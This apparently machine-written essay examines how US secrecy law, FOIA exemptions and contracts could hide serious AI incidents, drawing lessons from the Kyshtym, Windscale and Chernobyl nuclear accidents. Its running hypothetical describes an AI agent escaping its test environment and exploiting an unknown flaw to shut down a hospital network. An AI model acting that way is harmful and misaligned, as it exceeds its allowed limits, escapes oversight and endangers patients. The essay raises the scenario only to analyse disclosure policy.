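# National-security secrecy over serious AI incidents and findings

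## How a state can keep a technical incident secret

National-security secrecy is the set of laws, contracts and working habits by which a government keeps information from people who might use it against the country. Governments built most of it around weapons, spies and diplomacy, and now extend it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose AI models and the systems built on them. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 called for deeper partnerships with AI companies and directed agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026).

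This kind of secrecy can also cover accidents. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its intended limits. A finding is a result from testing or research that reveals a danger before it causes harm. Outsiders have reason to want to know about both, if only because they may be running the same software.

Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer network without step-by-step instructions. The agent gets out of its test environment, exploits a previously unknown software flaw, and shuts down a hospital group's network for two days. Within hours, the company's engineers know what happened, but the hospital's staff don't know why their computers are down. Under American law, who else can find out, and who could stop them, depends less on how bad the accident was than on whether the information about it belongs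 to the company or to the government.

### What officials may classify

Classification is a formal government decision that makes unauthorised disclosure of information punishable. In the United States, the president sets almost all the rules, with nuclear weapons information the most notable exception. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* blames this reliance on the president for decades of excess secrecy. The current rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which later presidents have left in force. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, still named the order as the source of the rules in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (August 2026).

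An official may classify information only if four conditions hold together:

- The official has classification authority. The president, the vice president and agency heads have it, as do officials whom the president designates or to whom those people delegate it in writing.
- The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
- The information falls into one of eight listed categories.
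- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

The expected damage sets the level, from Confidential through Secret to Top Secret.

The categories would rarely prevent classification. They include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. An agent that can break into hospitals plausibly fits both. The main obstacle is the requirement that the government own or control the information. If the company built the agent with its own money and tested it on its own machines, its logs and internal report are private, and no official can classify them, however dangerous they are. Nothing in the order would prevent the chief executive from describing the accident at a press conference.

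This changes if the company was running the test for the Defense Department, because the results are then information it produced for the government, and an official can classify them. If an agency ran the test itself, the results belong to the government even though the model is private. Classification can therefore reach findings under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which includes a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models. The position is less clear if the company only reports the accident to an agency. Whatever the agency then writes is government information. The company's own copy of what it sent probably is not, but the 2009 order does not define "control", and a company that depends on the agency's goodwill may not want to dispute the point.

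Unlike other companies, an agency's contractors, licensees and grantees must also protect any information that their staff originate and believe requires classification. They must send it promptly to the agency concerned, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. They face sanctions for disclosing classified information without authority, including loss of access to it, which is a serious penalty for a firm that depends on defence work. Criminal liability comes from separate statutes such as the Espionage Act.

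The order bars officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, in order to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency, or to restrain competition. Because the ban depends on motive, it doesn't rule out secrecy about accidents. An official who classifies the hospital report to spare the agency humiliation breaks the rule, but one who classifies it because it describes an unpatched flaw does not, even though the embarrassing facts are hidden in both cases. Outsiders can seldom tell which motive applied, since the evidence they would need is in the report.

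Enforcement is mostly internal. People with authorised access may challenge a classification, and the order protects them from retribution. Outsiders may ask an agency to review a document for declassification. Both kinds of appeal go to an interagency panel. ISOO counted more than 1,200 appeals awaiting a decision in August 2026, over half of which had reached the panel because an agency missed its own deadline. The order gives private persons no right they can enforce in court.

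Once an official with original classification authority has classified a type of information, anyone who restates it must carry the marking forward, and needs no classification authority to do so. An agency can write the decision into a guide, which staff and contractors then apply to each document. In fiscal year 2017, agencies reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that ISOO has published no government-wide count since, because the data from agencies were too poor to use. A single line in a classification guide saying that failures of a certain class of AI system are Secret could therefore keep many incidents secret without anyone considering each one.

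Classification is supposed to expire after ten years by default if the official can't set an earlier date, though officials can extend the term to 25. Even ten years is longer than large language models have been on the market, and declassification can also run late. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) objects that records of the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 remained classified more than two decades later, against the commission's stated wishes. The board, which advises the president and Congress, also took part in a public discussion of how overclassification slows the sharing of intelligence inside the government. Such delays harm security, and they would equally affect a warning about a faulty AI system.

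### Two statutes that bind private inventors and researchers

Congress has twice given the government power over information that the government neither produced nor funded. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred control of atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission and, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, kept the Manhattan Project's rigid information controls. The act also created a category called Restricted Data. The Energy Department's current rules, in the eCFR's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), define this as information on designing, making or using nuclear weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to generate energy, except for information the government has since released.

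Lawyers describe Restricted Data as "born secret". Under the 2009 executive order, information is unclassified until an official classifies it, but new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed classified until the Department of Energy's director of classification rules on it. The rules also prohibit automatic declassification, so its classification does not expire after a set time. Information produced privately in the United States, without a government contract, has one safeguard, which is that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must determine in writing whether it is Restricted Data and cannot delegate the task.

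It is unclear how far this power would survive a constitutional challenge. In 1979 the government won a preliminary injunction that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no appeals court ruled on the merits.

AI has no equivalent statute. The hospital accident would fall well outside this one, but some AI findings would fall within it. If a company's own testers got a model to produce details of a warhead design, the output could meet the definition of Restricted Data no matter who had paid for the test. A born-secret law for AI would go much further and remove the ownership obstacle entirely, so the engineers in California would be holding classified information as soon as they read their own logs.

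Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government may impose a secrecy order on a patent application if it believes that publication would be "detrimental to national security". The Patent Office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not reveal the invention until the government withdraws the order (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Most orders cover inventions that the government helped to develop, but some, nicknamed "John Doe" orders, cover inventions in which it has no property interest. The Federation of American Scientists (2017) counted 39 new John Doe orders in fiscal year 2017 and found that agencies renewed most existing orders year after year. The Federation of American Scientists (2007) had earlier called John Doe orders a constitutional anomaly because they appear to restrict private speech, and noted that nobody had successfully challenged them in court.

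Use of the Act has grown quickly in recent years. Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 45 new orders in fiscal year 2020, 125 in 2023 and 356 in 2024. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored most of the new orders in 2024, when 6,471 orders were in effect overall. The figures don't show how many concerned AI.

The Act matters less for incidents than its reach suggests, because it applies only to patent applications and an accident is not an invention to patent. It could silence a researcher who sought a patent on a new way of making AI agents break into networks, or on a new defence against such attacks. It does not apply to a company that keeps its methods as trade secrets and files no application.

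### Keeping unclassified information back

Most of what the public never hears about is not classified. Unclassified withholding means keeping information from the public by policy or discretion, without classifying it. The main legal check on it is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. FOIA doesn't apply to companies, so if the California company tells no agency about the hospital, a journalist has no record to request under it.

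Once a record exists, the agency can withhold it if an exemption applies. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Coalition opposition to the Defense Department’s proposal to exempt controlled unclassified information* (2026), a letter from July 2026, describes several exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records, which must meet the four conditions above, as FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1* explains. Exemption 3 covers anything that another statute protects, Exemption 5 an agency's internal deliberations, and Exemption 6 personal privacy. The 2009 order also lets an agency classify a document after someone has requested it, provided that the agency decides document by document and a senior official takes part personally or directs the work.

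Exemption 4 probably matters most for AI companies. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency has obtained from outside. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The company does not have to show that release would cause it substantial competitive harm. Companies mostly keep incident reports private, so an agency that promises confidentiality to get a report also makes that report much more likely to be exempt from FOIA.

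Agencies also mark much material as "controlled unclassified information", a label for records that need careful handling but don't qualify as secret. At present the label alone doesn't justify refusing a FOIA request. The Pentagon wants to change that for some of its records through a draft dated June 2026, which is in a bundle of legislative proposals that opens with the Defense Department's *Authority to Retain Certain Military Technicians Who Lose Dual Status*. The draft would let the Secretary of Defense exempt controlled unclassified information if disclosure would reveal vulnerabilities in defence operations or programmes whose exploitation would probably cause significant disruption or damage, and if the public interest does not outweigh the harm to the department. The Secretary could therefore withhold a record even if the public interest and the harm were equal. The department argues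 that a uniform rule would make decisions more consistent than the current patchwork.

The coalition warns that the draft would hide huge volumes of ordinary records from the public, and gives military housing safety reports as an example of what the label now covers. That may overstate the draft's reach, since mould in barracks is hard to describe as an exploitable vulnerability. But a report on an AI system that failed during a defence programme describes a vulnerability almost by definition, so the new exemption would fit it closely.

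Delay can also keep records secret for months without an exemption. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites government figures showing that the Pentagon took more than 260 days on average to answer complex requests in a recent year, and granted fewer than 17 per cent of requests in full.

Partnership secrecy is confidentiality that a government and a company create by contract or agreement. A contract can turn the company's private knowledge into information produced for the government, which officials may then be able to classify. It also brings the company under the National Industrial Security Program. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes the program as safeguarding classified information that the government releases to contractors, licensees and grantees. An agreement can also require a company to keep silent about matters that no official has classified.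 If the hospital group sued, the government might invoke the state secrets privilege, its power to keep sensitive evidence out of court. All this can happen without the public knowing that an agreement exists.

There is a reasonable case for promising companies confidentiality, because a firm that expects a lawsuit or a headline from every report will report as little as it can. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 follows this reasoning. It shields companies from liability when they share information on cyber threats, and exempts what they share with the government from FOIA. The liability protections expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts, and banks, utilities and other industries want them extended to 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The law gives up disclosure to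 the public in return for notification, meaning that a government or an affected party learns of a danger. That is often a good trade for an unpatched flaw, but a poor one if the government receives the warning and does nothing, because nobody outside can tell.

### Five audiences, and three things to hide from them

A government can tell some groups about an incident and not others, so "secret" is an incomplete description unless it is clear from whom. Outside the company and the agencies that already know, there are at least five such groups: the legislature, other companies, allied states, rival states and the public.

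Congress is usually the easiest audience to inform. Committees can take classified evidence in closed session, and FOIA's exemptions don't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress. But members who learn of the hospital accident in a closed session can't explain to voters why they want a new law. Other companies need the technical detail most, since their own agents may be about to do the same thing, but they are also the competitors the first company most wants to keep it from.

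Under the 2009 order, American officials must presume that unauthorised disclosure of information from a foreign government would damage national security. So if the British government told American officials in confidence about a British AI accident, they would start from a presumption against telling the American public. Most secrecy is aimed at rivals, but their intelligence services may learn of an accident while the public of the country where it happened does not.

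A government can choose which parts of an incident to hide (the event, its consequences or the method), as well as whom to hide them from. In the hospital case, the event is that an AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a network. The consequences are the two lost days and whatever happened to patients. The method is the software flaw and the techniques the agent used to find and exploit it.

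A state may be right to hide how an attack was carried out even when it would be wrong to hide that the attack happened. Until every affected system has a patch, anyone who learns the method can repeat the attack, and patients gain nothing from knowing it. Knowing that the attack happened helps an attacker much less, while the hospital needs that information to look for further damage and lawmakers need it to judge whether the testing was reckless. The consequences should be disclosed too, because the people harmed have the strongest claim to know and casualty figures rarely give anyone technical knowledge they could use.

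The 2009 order already provides ways to make this split. Officials must mark which portions of a document are classified and which are not. If the classified portion is small, they should move it to a classified addendum whenever practicable, so that the rest can circulate. An agency could publish the hospital report without the description of the flaw.

Disclosing that something happened sometimes helps others work out how to do it. The news that something is possible can be a large part of a discovery; after Hiroshima, every physicist knew that an atomic bomb would work. The problem is worse for findings, because a test result such as "this model can break that kind of encryption" is both an event and a strong hint at a method. Officials may also classify a compilation of harmless facts if together they reveal something that none reveals alone. That rule is sensible, but a nervous agency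 could stretch it to cover most incident reports. These are reasons to argue about particular details or to delay some of them, but they don't justify a general practice of denying that accidents have happened.

Keeping an incident secret from rival states can also prevent cooperation with them. Accidents sometimes lead governments to agreements they had not managed to reach before, a pattern known here as incident-driven cooperation. The Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, for instance, led within months to a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. An accident can have that effect only if other states know of it and believe the account they receive. They may learn of it from the responsible state or through independent detection, when outsiders who don't depend on that state or company discover it themselves. Other states will probably find an AI incident harder to believe than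 a reactor accident. Any country can measure fallout that crosses its border, but an agent that misbehaves inside a company's test network leaves nothing for a foreign laboratory to sample. If Washington told Beijing that an American model had nearly escaped control, but withheld every technical detail, Chinese officials would have to judge whether this was a warning or an attempt to talk China into slowing down. Withholding technical details is reasonable taken alone, but it makes the event harder to believe, so a government that wanted an agreement would have to decide how much to reveal.

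## Two nuclear accidents of 1957: Kyshtym and Windscale

In the autumn of 1957, eleven days apart, the Soviet Union and Britain each had a serious accident at a plant that made plutonium for bombs. The Soviet government hid its accident for more than thirty years. The British government admitted its own almost at once but withheld the full inquiry report. Neither government was keeping secrets mainly from its enemies, and an enemy that found out did not make the information public.

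### The explosion at Mayak

The Soviet plant, Mayak, stood in the southern Urals, in a closed city code-named Chelyabinsk-40. The accident is named after Kyshtym, a nearby town. Extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel leaves a hot, intensely radioactive liquid, which Mayak kept in cooled underground tanks. One tank's cooling failed, and nobody repaired it in time. As the liquid dried out, it left nitrate and acetate salts, which can explode if they get hot enough.

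The nuclear waste exploded on 29 September 1957, at about 350 degrees Celsius. The blast burst a 160-ton concrete cover and threw out 20 million curies of radioactive material, which settled over 20,000 square kilometres where 270,000 people lived, according to the Environment & Society Portal. (One curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium.) Most of the material fell close to the plant, and about a tenth drifted away as a plume. The explosion was chemical, like one at a fertiliser store, and involved no nuclear chain reaction.

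At first the authorities told residents nothing. On 6 October they began moving 10,000 people, still without giving a reason, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *Kyshtym disaster* (2020). There is no agreed death toll.

### Reconstructing an accident from papers about deer

Some news got out early but had little effect. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident", though it blamed weapons tests, and in 1959 an Austrian paper described an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. Both reports appear in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (Soran and Stillman, 1982), a study from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

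In November 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist exiled in London, mentioned the accident in *New Scientist*, writing that buried nuclear waste had erupted like a volcano and killed hundreds of people. Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, publicly dismissed the story. His organisation had run Windscale in 1957 and had an interest in public confidence in nuclear waste storage, but he may have been sincere, since many scientists agreed with him. In a 1979 review in *Science*, W. Stratton and others judged a steam explosion in a waste tank "most improbable", as *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts.

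Medvedev soon had a witness. Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who had emigrated to Israel, wrote to newspapers that he had once driven through the area, past a sign telling drivers to keep going at top speed for the next 20 or 30 kilometres. On both sides he saw only the chimneys of destroyed houses. Tumerman carefully distinguished what he had seen from local people's accounts of a nuclear explosion at a military plant that had killed or injured many people.

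Medvedev searched Soviet scientific journals for the cause. He reasoned that ecologists would have used a huge contaminated area to study how radioactive material moves through plants and animals. Their papers omitted the source of the contamination, but they named species and described lakes, and he used these details to work out the location.

A team at Oak Ridge, another American government laboratory, then repeated the exercise. Stanley Auerbach, a member of the team, explained its reasoning at a public meeting in May 1979, recorded in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Another Perspective of the 1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979). The team had at least 115 Soviet articles. Some reported up to 3.4 millicuries of strontium-90 per square metre, which is close to a harmful dose and far more than researchers would normally spread on purpose. One study had collected 21 contaminated deer.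 Deer range widely, and these were presumably a sample from a larger herd, so the contaminated area had to be large. The papers repeatedly mentioned three lakes, the biggest of them about 20 square kilometres.

The land held over a hundred times as much strontium-90 as caesium-137. This didn't fit Medvedev's account, because reactors produce the two in similar amounts. Auerbach thought this ruled out a simple venting of old stored waste and looked for a technological explanation.

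Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach published *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* in *Science* in July 1980. They wrote that an accidental release of fission wastes into the air appeared to be confirmed. They placed it within 50 kilometres of the town of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*. They worked largely from articles that Soviet censors had allowed into print, yet they had the right area and were only a few months off on the date.

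The team's independent detection still drew partly on government material. It used files that the CIA had released, as well as accounts by emigrants. When a commissioner asked Auerbach whether he had seen intelligence material on the accident, he said the question was very difficult for him to address, but that what he knew of such material had not altered his presentation.

The Soviet government continued to deny the Kyshtym accident. Visiting American safety officials showed their hosts a *New York Times* article about it, and the hosts replied that they knew nothing of it and dealt only with peaceful power plants. The government admitted the accident in 1989, three years after Chernobyl.

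### What reached the CIA

The CIA had heard about the accident long before Medvedev wrote. The Environment & Society Portal gives the usual account, in which the agency had a clear picture of events by 1960 from informants and aerial photographs, and officials kept it from the public to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant in Washington State. The claim about what the agency knew needs separate evidence from the claim about why it kept quiet.

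Most of that evidence comes from a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Richard Pollock of Critical Mass, a citizens' group concerned with nuclear safety, asked for the files in September 1977. In November the CIA released 14 items, most of them with deletions, and withheld another 15 entirely. The released reports survive in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*, because a member of the commission had asked his own staff in 1978 what the government knew. The main ones are these:

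| Date of CIA report | When the accident supposedly happened | What the source described |
|---|---|---|
| May 1958 | Spring 1958 | An atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province, with several score dead |
| March 1959 | Winter 1957 | An accident at the "Kasli" atomic plant, after which food shops in a nearby city closed and people panicked |
| August 1959 | Before June 1959 | Contaminated soil, and several settlements moved elsewhere |
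| February 1961 | March 1958 | An explosion that wrecked part of the plant at Kyshtym |
| December 1961 (two reports) | May 1961 in one, April 1960 in the other | Red dust on the trees, and hospital patients whose skin was coming off |
| September 1976 | About 1956 | An explosion that lit up the sky, which newspapers called the northern lights |
| March 1977 | 1958 | A blast at a store of waste from military reactors |

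Within eight months of the accident, the agency had a report of a deadly explosion in the right province, and within two years it had heard about contaminated food and resettled villages. The first report was fairly strong for its kind because several Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world fair had told the story independently and consistently. By February 1961, the agency also had a source who had heard that waste from a plant near Kyshtym had contaminated large areas.

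These reports give a less clear picture. The sources disagreed about the date by as much as five years. An undated summary of the plant put an explosion in the spring of 1958, but also reported an atomic test there in October 1959, after which shops had to hand over food to be destroyed. Several sources were repeating what friends had told them. The man who described the wrecked plant didn't know whether the explosion was nuclear or chemical. In December 1976, after Medvedev's article, the agency's photographic analysts looked for a waste site near Blagoveshchensk, the wrong town, and found nothing.

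The withheld documents might show that the agency knew more. Twelve of the 15 date from 1958 to 1963, and the Office of Scientific Intelligence, which did analysis, handled the decision on one dated April 1961. The released files also include no aerial photographs from the period, so they can't establish what such photographs showed.

There is, however, good evidence of what the agency believed much later. In October 1978 its acting director of scientific intelligence wrote a secret memo to the head of the CIA, which the agency released in 2009 as *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978). He was sure that there had been an accident, but he called it a reactor accident. The actual cause was a massive explosion in a waste store, which he dismissed as "a scientifically incredible event". He presumably had access to the withheld files and had little reason to mislead his own director. The agency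 therefore knew early that something serious had happened, and roughly where, but 21 years later it still had the cause wrong.

### Why the agency kept quiet

None of the released documents from 1958 to 1961 discusses whether to tell the public. Any claim about the agency's motives in those years is therefore inference, including the claim that it was protecting the nuclear industry.

In its 1977 reply to Pollock, the CIA gave legal grounds for its deletions and refusals, saying that some material was classified, some would expose intelligence sources and methods, and some would invade people's privacy. These grounds are believable, because several of the sources had lived in the region or had friends there, and a detailed story about closed shops in one city could have helped Soviet security officers find them. But protecting sources doesn't explain why the US government never mentioned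 the accident even in general terms, which could have embarrassed Moscow during the Cold War.

The 1978 memo is the only direct evidence of motive in the files. An advisory panel on nuclear intelligence had suggested publishing an unclassified account to stop exaggerated stories in the press. The acting director advised against it. He wrote that Americans were arguing fiercely about the safety of nuclear power and the storage of waste, and that the CIA might "get caught in the middle". This is evidence that the agency was protecting itself. It may also count against the theory that the agency was protecting the industry, at least in 1978, since people who ran waste stores would have welcomed an official statement that no waste store had exploded.

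Critical Mass was right to charge, as NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported at the time, that the agency had kept its knowledge secret for nearly 20 years. The stronger charge fits the Energy Department better than the CIA, because the department was responsible for Hanford and had its own waste to defend. In January 1978 its under secretary, Dale Myers, told a congressional committee chairman that the CIA reports gave "no basis whatsoever" for blaming mismanaged waste. Myers could fairly have called the CIA's March 1977 report hearsay, but he was wrong to say there was no basis, because that report, released two months before he wrote, blamed the accident on negligent storage of plutonium wastes.

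Even so, a coordinated cover-up seems unlikely, because the best public confirmation of Medvedev's story came from Oak Ridge, one of the Energy Department's own laboratories. The files do show that a rival government can detect an accident and have its own reasons to say nothing. The CIA had informants to protect and, later, a domestic argument to avoid. Washington's knowledge of the accident did not help the Soviet citizens living on contaminated land.

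### The fire at Windscale

Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, had two reactors, known as piles, that made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bombs. Each was a large block of graphite holding uranium fuel. Fans drove two tons of air a second through it and up a tall chimney, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Radiation gradually stores energy in graphite, so the operators had to heat it from time to time to release that energy safely. During the ninth such heating, in October 1957, fuel in the first pile caught fire. Staff discovered the fire on 10 October and put it out with water the next day.

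The public quickly learned of the fire and the contaminated milk. Radioactive iodine had drifted over farmland, where cows ate it with the grass and passed it into their milk. In people, it collects in the thyroid gland. *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation* (Flynn, 2023) recounts that the authorities confiscated and disposed of milk from 200 square miles of countryside. They could not have done this secretly, because every farmer in the area had to be told why the milk was worthless.

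On 15 October the chairman of the Atomic Energy Authority announced an inquiry under Sir William Penney, who directed Britain's atomic weapons research. Penney's committee sat at Windscale for nine days, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The committee delivered the report on 26 October. The prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish it, against the advice of the Atomic Energy Authority. Parliament and the public instead received a White Paper, a government statement that used the report as its technical basis. The full report came out in January 1988, when the papers reached the thirty-year limit that then applied to British official records.

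Macmillan's reason had more to do with the United States Congress than with Soviet spies. Britain and America had built the atomic bomb together during the war, but the Americans ended the partnership in 1946. By October 1957 Macmillan was close to restoring it. Lorna Arnold, the historian of the British nuclear programme who saw his copy of the report in the Downing Street files, said in Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out* that Macmillan feared the accident would help those Americans who still opposed cooperation. He wrote in his diary that publishing the report as it stood might endanger the chance of getting Congress to agree.

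This is much better evidence of motive than anything in the Kyshtym files, because it comes from the man who made the decision, at the time he made it. The Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the plant and knew what in the report might be useful to a foreign bomb programme, still favoured publication. Some of the technical detail may have deserved protection, but Macmillan's main concern was to keep the Americans' good opinion of British competence, so he withheld an honest account of the failure from the British public.

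Congress changed the law in 1958, and the two governments signed an agreement on nuclear defence that July. It is hard to say whether secrecy helped, because the Americans already knew about the fire from the newspapers and had strong reasons of their own to cooperate after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite on 4 October 1957.

The partial account that Macmillan allowed still did some good. Three more White Papers followed the first, and *Windscale, 1957* (Arnold, 1992), the standard history, has a chapter on them. They covered the Authority's organisation and safety arrangements as well as the technical causes, and in 1959 Parliament introduced licensing for commercial reactors. The main loss was the candour of the original report, in which Penney's committee had criticised the pile's instruments and the organisation behind the operators as well as the operators' own decisions.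 For thirty years other engineers had to rely on what the government had chosen to take from it.

Publishing it might also have calmed people, though Arnold's history gives some reason for doubt. It describes a folklore of black smoke and slaughtered radioactive cattle that grew up around the fire. The fire caused no deaths or known injuries at the time, though later estimates put the eventual cancer deaths at about 100. A pit disaster in Scotland killed 17 miners the following month, and most people soon forgot it. Radiation would probably have frightened the public more than coal mining, whatever Macmillan had published.

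### The lesson about waste tanks

Secrecy about Kyshtym did more damage to safety than secrecy about Windscale. The Kyshtym accident showed that stored waste could dry out and explode if its cooling failed, without any nuclear reaction. Anyone who kept similar waste in tanks needed to know this, including the operators of Hanford. Construction of Hanford's 149 single-shell tanks began in 1944 and continued until 1964, seven years after the Soviet tank exploded.

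American experts instead used their own experience to argue that the accident could not have happened. In his 1978 letter, Myers wrote that the department's safety analysts could not conceive of a credible accident in which radioactive waste exploded. He also assumed that Soviet storage in the 1950s had been broadly similar to American storage. The department took these statements as reassurance, when together they should have been alarming. If the two countries stored waste in similar ways and a Soviet tank had exploded, the American analysts were missing something.

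Soran and Stillman made the same mistake four years later, in a study the Energy Department had requested. They accepted that land near Kyshtym was contaminated, but blamed years of careless discharges into the river Techa and fumes from the plant's chimney. Their suspicion of the Techa was well founded, as the river had been highly radioactive by the mid-1950s, so they weren't simply defending the department's position. They also considered a chemical explosion of ammonium nitrate and solvent in a dried-up waste pond, which is quite close to what had happened in the tank. But they treated it as a speculative addition to their theory, and still rejected a waste accident as the cause of the contamination.

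The CIA could not have explained the Kyshtym explosion in 1959, because only the Soviet government knew the cause. An early American announcement of the accident might still have led scientists to search the Soviet journals sooner, perhaps in the late 1960s, when enough of the articles had appeared. In 1990, the year after Moscow admitted the accident, Congress ordered the Energy Department to identify the Hanford tanks that might release waste through uncontrolled rises in temperature or pressure. Mayak's engineers had known about this danger since 1957, but the Soviet disclosure may not have prompted the order, because American engineers had their own reasons to worry about the tanks by then.

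## Chernobyl and the convention on early notification

The Soviet government was still denying the Kyshtym accident when a power reactor exploded at Chernobyl, north of Kiev, on 26 April 1986. This time fallout reached Sweden within about a day, and Swedish scientists had narrowed down its source before Moscow announced anything. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a treaty that obliges states to report such accidents to one another. But the treaty doesn't require anyone to tell the public, and it lets each government choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

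### From the explosion to the announcement

The reactor exploded at about half past one on a Saturday morning, during a test of its emergency power supply. The Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's top committee, had bad information at first. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes the first official report, in which officials claimed that the fire was out by 3:30 a.m. and that nobody needed to leave the nearby town of Pripyat. Some of the early silence was therefore due to confusion. Confusion could no longer excuse it by Sunday afternoon, when the authorities began evacuating most of Pripyat's 45,000 people and the Soviet media still reported nothing.

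At half past seven on Monday morning, an employee's shoes set off a radiation detector at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm. Managers could not find the source and sent about 800 people away from the site, according to the Kyiv Post. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) describes the rest of the day. Other Swedish sites, Finland and Denmark also reported raised radiation. Sweden's defence research institute heard about Forsmark at 12:15 and analysed an air filter it had just taken from its Stockholm station. The mix of isotopes pointed to a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 13:00 the defence institute had listed five possible sites, including Chernobyl. Sweden had built the filter network to verify bans on nuclear tests.

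Soviet nuclear officials in Moscow told enquirers that they knew of no incident, according to RFE/RL, but the Politburo was discussing an announcement that same day. In the published record of the CPSU Politburo (1986), General Secretary Mikhail Gorbachev called for a quick statement, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, until recently the ambassador in Washington, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko wanted wording that would not cause panic.

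Nobody in that record mentions Sweden. Some Soviet leaders expected the accident to be discovered and preferred to announce it first, so the usual story that Sweden forced them to admit it may be a little too simple. But they had already let two days pass, and Dobrynin's argument was persuasive only because foreigners had instruments that Moscow could not control.

At nine that evening, the television news carried a few sentences from TASS, the state news agency. TASS said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that the victims were receiving aid, and that the government had set up a commission. Christensen (1986) reported in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident* that TASS also called it the first such accident in the Soviet Union. That claim was false, because there had been an earlier accident at Kyshtym.

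Westerners in Kiev telephoned their embassies with rumours of up to 3,000 deaths, according to UPI (1986). The Soviet government reported two deaths, which was correct for the first day, but its record made even a true figure hard to believe. An American intelligence memo called the figure "preposterous", based on a guess that about 100 people had been close to the reactor. Another 28 people died of acute radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*.

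Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May. He claimed that his government had passed on reliable information as soon as it received it, and accused the United States and its allies of exploiting the disaster.

### What Soviet citizens did not learn

Detection abroad ended the secrecy about the accident itself, but Soviet officials still kept much about its consequences secret. The Politburo set up a group to manage the accident, and the journalist Alla Yaroshinskaya copied its minutes in 1991. They recorded 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment on 12 May, including 345 with symptoms of radiation sickness. The public heard neither figure. On 8 May the group noted that the Health Ministry had raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold. Yaroshinskaya argues that officials then emptied the hospitals by changing the definition of who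 was at risk. The minutes are consistent with that but don't prove it, and the number of patients was still rising four days after the change.

In August the group received advice to spread contaminated meat as widely as possible around the country by mixing one part with ten parts of normal meat in sausages and tins. Dilution reduces the dose to any one person, but the plan depended on keeping shoppers unaware, because few would have knowingly bought the meat.

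The Soviet state soon formalised its secrecy. The *List of Information Subject to Classification* (1986) has 26 entries, and a KGB copy is dated 8 July. The first entry, marked Secret, is information revealing the true reasons for the accident. Others cover totals for radiation sickness and for food contaminated above the legal limits. A government commission approved a further list in September 1987, according to the Wilson Center's *Decision Nº 123 of a Government Commission* (1987). In November 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Gorbachev, complaining that it was illogical for foreigners to know more about the disaster than Soviet citizens. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), a second volume of the documents, summarises his letter.

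Gromyko's fear of panic deserves some weight. Sweden's radiation institute practised what it called complete openness, but found that the public was not always satisfied. Chemists sold more iodine tablets even though the institute kept repeating that nobody needed them. But Swedish farmers kept their cows indoors while the grass was unsafe, which they could not have known to do without being told.

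### Warnings inside the Soviet nuclear industry

Secrecy may have done the most harm before the explosion. The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that used graphite to sustain the nuclear reaction and boiling water to carry away the heat. It had two dangerous features.

The first concerned steam, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. Neutrons keep the reaction going, so in some conditions extra steam sped it up, which produced more heat and still more steam.

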